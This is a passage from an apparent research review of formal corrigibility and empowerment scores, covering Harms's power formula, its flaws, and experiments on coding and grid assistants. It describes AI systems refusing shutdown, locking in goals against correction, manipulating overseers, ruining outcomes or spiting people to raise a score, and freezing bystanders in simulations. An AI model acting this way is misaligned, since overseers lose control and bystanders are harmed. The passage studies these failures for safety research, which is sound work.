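A stricter measure also makes the earlier problem with negative empowerment worse, because a lower similarity then raises the score. For an AI with an empowerment of −20, the 99-to-1 shift raises the score to about −11 with Harms's order and to −4 with the reverse order. Harms had also written a separate formula for manipulation that does not have this fault:

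manipulation(π) = (1 + max(0, −empowerment(π))) / sim − 1,

where sim is the same similarity factor. For the AI with an empowerment of −20, manipulation is 20 if it leaves values alone and about 39 if it also causes the shift. The corrigibility score does not use this formula.

The philosophy course and the flattery lead to the same probabilities, so better arithmetic would still not distinguish them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe an AI that can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. Bob objects to the material beforehand and wants it afterwards. They note that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable.

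Real data can be just as ambiguous. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that two groups of people based their moral judgements on fewer features of each case in later sessions. They may have stopped considering all the information, in which case an AI should perhaps ignore the change, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow their later judgements. To choose between these responses, the AI would need to know why the judgements changed.

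### Freezing for a moment

Harms suggested shrinking the comparison to a single moment. A hypothetical random device has a one in 10³⁰ chance each minute of freezing the AI for one minute, and the AI otherwise acts normally. The baseline is the values the overseer would have if the AI froze right now, which are nearly the same as their present values. If the AI built the overseer a fortress against propagandists last month, it still stands during the frozen minute, so the AI loses nothing by having built it. A minute is also too short for people to build a replacement AI.

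Krakovna and colleagues had made the same change to their side-effects penalty. They compared each state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing for just the last step, which removes its reason to put the vase back. They also found that this comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Harms's comparison would likewise miss the effect of a book that changes the overseer's mind next week.

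Their solution was to work out what would happen after each alternative if the agent then did nothing more. *Low impact agency* (2023) notes that this still misses effects after the end of the period examined. For values, looking far enough ahead to detect the book's effect also brings back the fortress problem, because the AI is penalised for protecting the overseer. When the AI lays the last brick, the comparison is between a future in which the overseer keeps their views and one in which the propagandists get through, so the similarity is 0.69 again.

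The measure also misses slow influence. Suppose the AI moves an overseer from an even split to 99 to 1 in a thousand equal steps, and the baseline moves with each step. For small changes, the divergence shrinks with the square of the change, so each step barely reduces the similarity. The product of all thousand similarity factors is still about 0.999, compared with 0.53 for a single jump.

Doing nothing can be misleading. Suppose the AI has just presented the case for a proposal, raising the overseer's support from 0.5 to 0.8. Presenting the case against would bring support back to 0.5. The similarity is 0.8 if the AI goes on to present the case against and 1 if it stops, so a baseline of doing nothing favours the one-sided version. Work on side effects has met related problems. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) objects that a step-by-step baseline removes every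 incentive for an agent to undo its own effects, including those it ought to undo. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) adds that inaction is not always a safe policy to compare with.

### The influence a task usually has

One of Harms's readers suggested that how much an AI may influence its overseer should depend on the task. An AI asked to teach philosophy should neither make a special effort to keep the overseer's views unchanged nor choose its explanations to push those views in some direction. It would compare simple ways of carrying out the instruction and avoid any with an unusual effect on the overseer's values. If it wasn't sure how much influence the overseer wanted, it would ask.

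This permits the philosophy course. It should also permit the fortress, because the reader wanted an exception for measures that plainly protect the overseer's safety or ability to communicate.

Harms thought the idea might work, but worried about how an AI would use the influence it was allowed. Suppose a propagandist offers resources to any AI that gives its overseer certain values. The AI could teach a course that changes the overseer's views by the usual amount, but in the direction the propagandist is paying for. The reader answered that both the amount and the kind of influence would have to be typical. The reader was less sure that the AI should turn down such offers without asking, since an overseer might welcome an insurance company's bribe to stop smoking.

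A limit on each lesson would not prevent a gradual conversion. Suppose each ordinary philosophy lesson is equally likely to double or halve the odds that a student accepts some view. An AI that always chooses a lesson that doubles the odds does nothing unusual in any one lesson, but after seven lessons it has moved the student from even odds to odds of 128 to 1. The pattern is visible only across the whole series, since seven ordinary lessons would all favour the view only 1 time in 128. The standard also depends on how people usually do the job. Salespeople often manipulate their customers, so the standard would allow considerable manipulation by an AI that had to sell something.

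Harms, who preferred training examples to formulas, suggested that developers begin with a few familiar tasks, work out as fully as possible what manipulation would look like in each, and train the AI to stay passive everywhere else. They could then gradually add more tasks.

### When the overseer changes their mind

Even without manipulation, an overseer's wishes can change, and whoever designs the score has to decide which ones count. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone with health problems tells an AI assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and help order fast food.

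The obvious rules for choosing which values count give an AI bad incentives. Suppose the AI adds up Bob's reactions as they occur. His reaction to the first piece of conspiracy material is worth −100, but once he believes it, each further piece is worth 100, so converting him produces a positive total over any period longer than two steps. If the AI instead judges everything by Bob's initial values, it leaves him alone if he starts as a sceptic but shows him the material forever if he starts as a believer. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible rules and found that each either rewarded unwanted influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable choice.

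Wei Dai had put the same question to Christiano in the discussion of Armstrong's post. Christiano hoped that a corrigible AI would help people correct its remaining flaws, so that small errors would shrink over time, and thought this was possible only if the AI answered to its current user. Wei Dai objected that the AI can change what the current user wants, so small errors about how people want their values to develop could add up to a large drift. Christiano agreed that this was an open problem but considered it less urgent. Christiano thought that changes in work, schooling, family life and religion over the past few centuries may have altered people's values in ways they wouldn't endorse more than AI will.

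### An average over all times

Harms first tried to treat every time equally. Each of T time steps gets its own environment, values and action, but there is only one domain, because people can care about the past and the future as well as the present. The score is

(1/T) Σ empowermentₜ(π) × sim(P(Vₜ | π), P(Vₜ | π₀)),

where Vₜ stands for the overseer's values at time t.

Under this formula, an early order never expires. If the overseer's first order is to turn everything into paperclips, the AI will always have some reason to do so, however often the overseer says they have changed their mind. Harms was not sure this was entirely bad, since an early order to make the world good would also remain in force if a brain tumour later changed what the overseer wanted.

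An invented example shows how earlier orders can still affect the outcome. An AI will build either a garden or a car park after three daily orders. Each day's overseer values the one they want at 50 and the other at −50, and each day's order is equally likely to be for either. If the AI follows only the last order, that day's overseer has a power of 50 and the others have none, so the average is 16.7. The average is the same if the AI follows only the first order. If it follows the majority, the average rises to 25, because each order is decisive half the time and so each overseer has a power of 25. Under this higher-scoring rule, somebody who orders a car park twice and then changes their mind will still get a car park.

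The averaged score can also give the AI a reason to refuse shutdown, because shutting down would deprive later overseers of a powerful and obedient agent. Suppose that on the first day the overseer can only let the AI continue or shut it down permanently, and that on each later day a running AI would give the overseer a power of 50. Being willing to obey a shutdown order adds 50 for the first day, but if the order comes, obeying it loses 50 for every later day. Over ten days, the AI scores higher by ignoring the order if the chance of receiving it is above one in nine. Over a thousand days, the threshold is one in 999.

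Evidence that later overseers would also want the AI switched off makes no difference, because the formula draws their values from the fixed value prior Q. For the same reason, the AI might refuse to spend resources today in case a future overseer has a use for them.

### Giving most weight to the present

Harms then proposed replacing the equal weights with the probability, given what the AI observes, that each time step is the present. A real machine has to work out the date from clocks, memories and other observations, so it must follow the same policy at any two moments that look alike to it. Under the revised score, an AI with a reliable clock acts almost entirely for its current overseer.

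In the garden example, the AI now follows the third day's order. In the shutdown example, if the present has weight w and the later days share the rest, the AI does better by ignoring the order only if the order's probability is above w/(1 − w), which is impossible when w is more than one half. But if the AI's clock broke and it lost track of the date, w could fall far enough to give the AI a reason to refuse again.

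The change weakens the protection against manipulation. If the AI is 99% sure what day it is, tomorrow's overseer has a weight of at most 1%. Cutting tomorrow's similarity factor from 1 to 0.2 would lower the AI's score by less than 1%, assuming its empowerment is the same on both days. Harms considered a separate penalty for manipulation, spread over a longer period, so that the AI would act mainly for the present overseer without manipulating past or future ones.

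A reader raised another worry, that an AI that cares only about today's overseer might rewrite itself so that it never answers to tomorrow's. On 6 November, for example, it would want its future selves to keep serving the overseer of 6 November.

Harms replied that a corrigible agent would instead point out the possible flaw to its overseer and ask whether to fix it, or do nothing if the overseer already knew. The formula treats everything after today as part of the domain, the part of the world that today's values are about. The AI will rewrite itself if the overseer's order shows that they want to bind their future selves, but not if the order shows that they want the AI to keep listening.

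The reply therefore depends on what the AI can infer from an order under the prior Q. Harms conceded that there would be a problem if almost everyone in Q who says "make paperclips" values nothing else. Suppose such people make up 1% of Q and always give that order, while everybody else gives it one time in a thousand. Then 91% of those who give the order care only about paperclips, and the AI has good reason to lock in that goal. If the others give it one time in ten, the figure falls to 9%. Because Harms's prior favours simple values, it may give too much weight to people with a single fixed aim.

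### Turner's deadline and Heitzig's discount

The score in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* compares the overseer's policy at time t with the AI's policy at a later time n, when the overseer may want something different. Suppose the overseer installs one of two policies at time t and, whichever they choose, there is a 10% chance that later events lead them to want the other. An AI that accepts the first correction and refuses all later ones scores 1 bit, while one that stays open to correction scores only 0.53 bits, because its final policy depends partly on those events. Turner's score is therefore higher for the lock-in that worried Harms's reader. Shortening the gap between t and n leaves less time for the overseer to change their mind, but also for a slow correction to take effect.

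Heitzig and Potham count every possible goal at every time, so they do not have to choose between old and new wishes. One of their axioms requires the total to rise when power comes sooner, and the AI's discount factor, γ_r, controls how strongly. With γ_r = 0.99, the present step gets only 1% of the total weight over an unlimited future. The present would outweigh all later steps together only if γ_r were below one half. A step ten turns away would then count for less than a thousandth as much as the present one, so the AI would hardly plan ahead.

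| Score | Whose wishes count | If the overseer orders A, then B |
|---|---|---|
| Turner | The overseer at the starting time | Favours an AI that keeps to A |
| Harms, averaged | Overseers at all times, equally | Gives both orders the same weight |
| Harms, present-weighted | Mainly the current overseer | Favours an AI that switches to B |
| Heitzig and Potham | Nobody's in particular | Favours keeping A and B within reach |

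Because the formula counts all possible goals and has no term for what people actually want, it doesn't penalise an AI for changing what they want, even by manipulation, and sometimes rewards it. In the earlier pause-button example, the AI tried to minimise an average, which was 0.00996 when there was a 5% chance that the person would want a pause. If the AI could reassure them until the chance was 1%, the average would fall to 0.00991, whether or not the reassurance was true.

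## What happens when an agent is trained to maximise the score?

Harms's power score compares the outcome for overseers when their order comes from their own values with the outcome when it comes from someone else's. An AI can raise the score by improving the first outcome or worsening the second. In late 2025, the year after publishing the formula, Harms showed that an AI that worsens the second outcome could ruin the world for the people it was supposed to serve.

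### A reward for ruin

The flaw appears when the two-dish example gains a third option. As before, overseers value the dish they want at 1 and the other at 0, and under Q they are equally likely to want either dish. The agent can now also ruin the meal, which is worth −r to everyone. One possible agent ruins the meal if the order matches what the overseer really wants, and otherwise serves the dish they ordered.

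The formula draws two independent sets of values, v and v′. It always scores the meal using v, but the agent always finds v′ when it checks what the overseer wants.

- In the first half of the formula, the order comes from v. It matches v′ half the time, and the agent then ruins the meal, for −r. The rest of the time it serves the dish ordered, which is the one v favours, for 1. The average is (1 − r)/2.
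- In the second half, the order comes from v′, so it always matches what the agent finds. The agent ruins every meal, and the average is −r.

The power is therefore

(1 − r)/2 − (−r) = (1 + r)/2.

The obedient agent has a power of 1 − ½ = ½. If r is 10, the ruinous agent scores 5.5 and the obedient one 0.5.

In real use, the order and the want belong to the same person, so they nearly always match. The agent behaves well only when they differ, which happens mostly inside the calculation. If people order the wrong dish one time in ten, the scores fall to 4.4 and 0.4, and the agent ruins nine meals out of ten. Harms described how, for the same reason, a very powerful AI might change itself so that nobody could correct it, then turn as much of the universe as possible into whatever people with typical values would find worst.

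A longer menu makes ruin more attractive. With n equally likely dishes, the order matches v′ in the first half only one time in n, so ruin lowers the score less there. The obedient agent scores (n − 1)/n, and the ruinous one scores (1 + r) times as much. With 100 dishes and r = 10, the scores are 0.99 and 10.89.

The agent must be able to distinguish what people want from what they order, but it doesn't have to do so reliably. If it judges correctly what someone wants with probability m, its power in the two-dish case is (m + r(2m − 1))/2. When r is 10, ruining meals scores higher than obeying once m exceeds about 52%. Harms's similarity factor doesn't prevent this either, because ruining a meal doesn't change what anyone wanted to eat.

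Harms included the subtraction so that a score of zero would mean having no power. The original reasoning was that the agent could not do much to hurt v in particular, because the second half gives it only v′. But an agent doesn't need to know v if it can choose something that nearly everyone in Q would hate. None of the researchers who read the formula seemed to notice this, though Harms thought few had checked the mathematics closely.

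### Two patches

The simpler of the two repairs Harms considered drops the subtracted half and keeps only the average value of the outcome when the order comes from v. The obedient agent then scores 1, and the ruinous agent scores (1 − r)/2, which is −4.5 when r is 10.

Without the subtraction, however, the score also rewards an agent for good outcomes unrelated to the order. If pizza is the only food in Queen Alice's kingdom, her local power becomes 80 instead of 0. Harms worried most about ambiguous orders. Suppose 95% of overseers in Q want dish A, and one of them gives an order the agent can't make out. Serving A scores 0.95. If the delay from asking again lowers the score by 0.1, asking scores only 0.9, so the agent guesses. Under the original formula, guessing scores nothing because it adds the same amount to both sides of the subtraction, while asking scores about 0.1. The patched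 score still gives the agent some reason to help people state their wishes clearly. But if most people in Q would want an AI to have more resources, an AI with unclear orders might gather power while it waited for better ones.

The other repair keeps the subtraction and adds a third independent draw of values, v*. In the second half, the order still comes from v′, but the agent now finds v* when it looks at what the overseer wants. The order therefore matches only half the time in both halves, and the ruin cancels out:

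(1 − r)/2 − (¼ − r/2) = ¼.

In the mismatched half of cases, the agent serves a dish that v favours half the time, which gives the ¼ inside the brackets. The obedient agent still scores ½, so ruin no longer gives an advantage.

An agent can still raise its score through spite. Suppose it always serves the dish ordered, but in a way that makes the outcome worth −r to anyone who wanted the other one, perhaps by destroying every farm that grows its ingredients. An order from v is worth 1. An order from v′ is worth 1 if the two sets of values agree and −r if they don't, for an average of (1 − r)/2. The difference is (1 + r)/2, the same score that ruin earned under the original formula. The agent only needs to know the order, not the overseer's values. Overseers who order what they want get it, and the harm falls on those who order by mistake, those who later change their minds, and everyone else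 who likes the other dish.

| Agent, with r = 10 | Original formula | Subtracted half dropped | Third draw added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ruins the meal if order and want match | 5.5 | −4.5 | 0.25 |
| Obeys, but spites anyone who wanted the other dish | 5.5 | 1 | 5.5 |

Harms had noticed the incentive for spite in 2024 but was unsure how much it mattered. Harms also thought the third draw complicated the formula without capturing what power means, and concluded that researchers should discard the formula except as a cautionary tale.

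Individual power, the measure that Heitzig and Potham use, has neither fault. It adds up people's capabilities and subtracts nothing, so an AI can't raise it by making outcomes worse.

### Near misses in score and in design

Harms had hoped that an AI could be useful even if it wasn't perfectly corrigible. Such an AI might notice itself planning to deceive its overseers, leave a note for the developers and shut down. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Harms said an almost corrigible AI might be good enough if people could use its help to correct it before it became much smarter. But when Wiblin asked what would win out in an AI that was 99% corrigible and 1% concerned with making paperclips, Harms replied that nobody knows.

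Later that year, Harms had a more basic doubt. An AI that ranks just below a perfectly corrigible one may still need large changes from a developer to become perfectly corrigible. For example, if neural networks can come close to perfect corrigibility but never reach it, a network that scored 99% would look almost finished, but gaining the last 1% would require a completely different kind of machine. Small changes to a network can also have large effects on its behaviour, so an adjustment meant to raise the score slightly could lower it a lot.

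One reader thought small adjustments might still be enough for an AI of moderate ability, which could do useful work, such as biotechnology research, without having to stay corrigible at every level of intelligence. The reader preferred to keep such an AI away from alignment research, because thinking about how an AI's values might break could make its own corrigibility break sooner. Harms had expected developers to make larger, deliberate changes between versions, and feared that any one of them could undo the progress so far.

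Harms also doubted that testing would reveal the remaining flaws, and compared the problem to repairing an engine that makes a grinding noise. A mechanic can replace parts until the noise stops, but the fault may still be there. Developers who kept adjusting an AI until its test results looked good might likewise remove the warning signs and leave the fault. Engineers usually find out whether an engine is fixed by running it, but doing the same with a very powerful AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Harms thought developers could learn which signs to look for from a good theory of how minds work, but that no such theory exists yet.

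### What it takes to estimate a score

Even without training an AI to maximise a score, developers could use it to compare systems they already have. To estimate Harms's power for a language model, a laboratory could repeat four steps many times:

1. Draw two sets of values, v and v′, from the value prior Q.
2. Have a second model write the order that somebody with values v would give, and the order that somebody with values v′ would give.
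3. Give each order to the agent, together with background information about a person with values v′.
4. Judge both results by v and subtract the second from the first.

Every step depends on an assumption. The laboratory has to choose Q, rely on a model to predict how people with unusual values would act, and find a way to judge results by values that may belong to nobody. Sampling error is another limit. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1, ten thousand repetitions would estimate the average to within about 0.01 but would probably miss a disaster that happens once in a million orders.

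A laboratory doing this should publish both averages as well as the difference. For r = 10, the averages are 1 and 0.5 for the obedient agent and −4.5 and −10 for the ruinous one. The difference ranks the ruinous agent higher, but anyone who saw the averages would know to avoid it.

To estimate Turner's score, testers would need to identify which policy the AI ends up with. A language model's policy covers its response to every possible conversation, so testers could compare only a sample of its behaviour. A million trials can produce at most a million different policies, so a direct estimate from the observed frequencies can't exceed about 20 bits, though the true figure could be far higher.

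Nobody appears to have computed Turner's score or Harms's on a trained model. When Harms spoke to Wiblin, essentially no empirical work had followed the 2024 proposal, with no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing it. The grid agents in *Corrigibility Transformation* learned to accept shutdown, but the experiment measured how often they accepted it, not how much influence their overseers had.

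Heitzig and Potham suggest drawing up the list of possible goals for their score from what large language models have learned about human goals in general. This would require statistics about people as a whole but no data about the particular person the AI is helping. They left estimating the score at scale to a companion paper. Their own training experiment used the small grid with a key and a locked door, and they said in 2025 that tests in large, safety-critical settings with real people were crucially needed.

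Another difficulty with real people is that transcripts rarely show what they truly value. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, counts people as disempowered if they act on distorted beliefs or on values that aren't authentically their own. Because of this difficulty, the study mainly measures the *potential* for disempowerment. A doctor, for instance, has the potential to disempower a patient because the doctor controls both the prescriptions and the patient's understanding of the illness, whether or not the doctor misuses that control. Potential is easier to observe than Harms's power, but it doesn't show what the assistant would have done if the person had wanted something else.

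### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Researchers who train assistants to empower people use a simpler quantity called effective empowerment. This is the mutual information between a person's actions and later states, given how the person actually behaves. It is much easier to calculate than information-theoretic empowerment, which takes the maximum over all ways of behaving. It also needs no list of goals or prior over values.

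Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest code while somebody is programming, in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Such assistants often begin well but then write too much, making choices that the programmer has to undo. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would write the routine parts and stop when there was a decision to make.

Their method relies on an upper limit. Let H stand for entropy, the uncertainty about something in bits. The effective empowerment of the programmer's next piece of text is

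I(next; future | text so far) = H(next | text so far) − H(next | future, text so far) ≤ H(next | text so far).

If the next piece is easy to predict, its entropy is low. Typing it gives the programmer little influence, so the assistant might as well type it for them.

The program builds the training data by cutting an existing piece of code at a random point and using a language model to estimate how probable the actual continuation is. It keeps the longest part of the continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to suggest that much. In an invented example, the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, so the running product is 0.95, 0.90, 0.81 and 0.41. With a threshold of 0.80, close to the one in the simulations, the assistant learns to suggest the first three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

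Ellis and colleagues trained three small models as assistants on 4,138 problems from a programming competition site. Another language model played the human programmer and wrote the training solutions. They then tested the assistants on 554 new problems. In each round, the simulated programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion and added a little code. The table shows the share of problems solved when the model that wrote the training solutions also played the programmer in the test.

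| Assistant | With the empowerment method | With the best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |

With a different model as the programmer, the method again came first for all three assistants, though its lead for Qwen3-8B was small (21.8% to 19.8%). In that comparison, the programmer accepted suggestions more often from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens (short chunks of text) but solved fewer problems with it, so acceptance alone is a poor guide to how much an assistant helps.

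Eighteen people also tried the method in a double-blind study. Each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone and then with two assistants in random order. Seventy-eight per cent said they preferred the assistant trained to empower them to an untrained one that stopped after 20 tokens. Participants accepted 8.08% of the trained assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it. The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. Some of the preference may be due to these fewer, shorter interruptions.

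This is good evidence that stopping at decisions makes an assistant more useful, but weak evidence about corrigibility, because nobody tried to stop the assistants or change their goals. The method also measures how predictable the text is, not how much a choice matters. Whether a variable is called *i* or *j* can be hard to predict and affects all the later code, so the method counts it as an important decision even if the programmer doesn't care.

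The experiment also avoids much of the danger of maximising a score, because the calculation only selects passages from existing code for the assistant to imitate. The assistant never searches for new ways to raise the programmer's empowerment, so it has little chance of finding a loophole like the one in Harms's formula.

### Helping one person at another's expense

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) trained assistants to seek a high score by trial and error in simulated five-by-five grids. Each grid contained a user, a bystander, walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal square and got a new goal on reaching it. The assistant could move boxes out of the way.

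One type of assistant learned to raise the user's effective empowerment, measured over the next three steps. Another type inferred the user's goal and helped them reach it. Neither was rewarded for helping the bystander. Yang and colleagues compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities and counted in how many the bystander had less effective empowerment.

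| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants took influence away from the bystander in several ways. Some stood on the bystander's goal square or built a narrow passage out of boxes and blocked it. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would never help the user. Assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps often did so when the bystander moved near the user.

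Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing an inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to stop them. The other type of assistant assumes that the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's empowerment, so it already allows for those movements and has less reason to stop them. The baseline may also have affected the last row, because an assistant that acts at random will sometimes freeze the bystander. This makes the baseline worse and a further loss harder to detect.

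A theorem in the same paper describes when this kind of harm occurs. Suppose an assistant takes actions that help the user but harm the bystander by at least δ each, and takes η more of them than the comparison assistant does. If the bystander gains at most ε from everything else the assistant does, the bystander is worse off overall whenever ηδ is greater than ε. For example, five extra actions that each do at least 0.2 of harm outweigh any other gains below 1. An assistant may therefore harm the bystander without intending to, because its reward doesn't account for the bystander.

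The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for empowering both the user and the bystander. In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The joint reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, and the method doesn't determine how much weight each person should get. A score that covers only the overseer would also miss harm to bystanders, since an agent could follow every order and still leave everyone else with less control over their lives.

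Calculations of this kind are becoming practical outside small grids. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate empowerment from the number of skills an agent could carry out from its current state, and train the agent to reach states that are good starting points for many skills. Their agent learned to build a house in Crafter, a survival game. But the empowerment here is the agent's own, and Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained this way could learn to seek power in general. Developers who adapt such methods to help people would have to make sure the calculation always uses the person's actions, not the assistant's.

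### Training on examples instead

Harms prefers to train an AI on carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour. This avoids training the AI to maximise a flawed formula, but somebody still has to decide what the examples should show.

Potham and Harms wrote a set of short stories, each with a verdict on whether the agent behaved corrigibly. They use an invented word, "anapartistic", because language models have learned to associate "corrigibility" with distracting ideas such as balancing the interests of many people. In one story, an agent finds a refrigerator door open, closes it and tells the overseer. This is judged corrigible because the overseer can easily warm the food later if they want it warm, but if the door was left open by mistake, the food may spoil, which can't be undone. In another, an agent draws pictures of cats because its overseer ordered them. The pictures don't give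 the overseer any extra power to correct the agent, but ignoring even one order would reduce that power.

Some verdicts are uncomfortable. In one example, an agent fails on corrigibility because it refuses an overseer's request for a pamphlet denying the Holocaust and offers accurate history instead. Potham and Harms would rely on other protections against such overseers, including certification, audits, legal liability and technical limits on what the AI can do regardless of its orders. Technical limits would restrict the overseer's control, so developers would have to decide which orders to block.

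Their research plan has four phases.

1. Researchers compare five approaches to training: fine-tuning on examples, trial and error with a formal score, feedback from human or AI judges, written principles combined with adversarial attacks, and newer techniques such as adjusting a model's internal activity. They also compare ways for the model to keep track of what its overseer wants, such as a written description or a searchable memory.
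2. They apply the successful methods to models with between 7 billion and more than 70 billion parameters, and check whether corrigibility survives further training and long periods of use.
3. An overseer tells a model to be helpful, harmless and honest with other people, then gives it an order that conflicts with those instructions. The model passes if it follows the earlier instructions well and switches when the new order arrives.
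4. Testers look for hidden resistance, attempts to escape and gradual manipulation. They also create situations in which the model appears to have something to gain by betraying its overseer.

The plan needs one correction because Harms has withdrawn the formula. Using it in trial-and-error training would reward the model for ruining outcomes whenever the overseer's orders matched what the overseer wanted. Researchers would need a different measure, or they could skip this training and still carry out the rest of the plan.

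People who don't fully understand corrigibility will label some training examples wrongly, and a capable AI may learn to produce whatever looks corrigible to them. One of Harms's readers worried that the examples would mix several ideas of manipulation, so which one the AI learned would be a matter of luck. Harms accepted that the first collection would be a mixture, and proposed starting with conservative cases that nobody disputes.

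Some of these worries are cheap to test. Harms estimated in 2024 that someone with a suitable set of examples could fine-tune an existing open model in a weekend for less than a couple of thousand dollars. Researchers could leave one aspect of corrigibility, such as repairing a broken stop button, out of the examples and see whether the model showed it anyway. That result would support Harms's view that the 2015 criteria all follow from a single property. They could also train a second model to be both corrigible and harmless, and see whether it resisted correction when the two aims conflicted.

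Harms also suggested testing people. Volunteers would read a short explanation of corrigibility and then say how a perfectly corrigible agent would act in various situations. Independent judges would score the answers, and the best would win a prize. If the highest-scoring answers to the same question disagreed, Harms would take this as strong evidence against the whole approach, because corrigibility would then be a less coherent idea than it seems.
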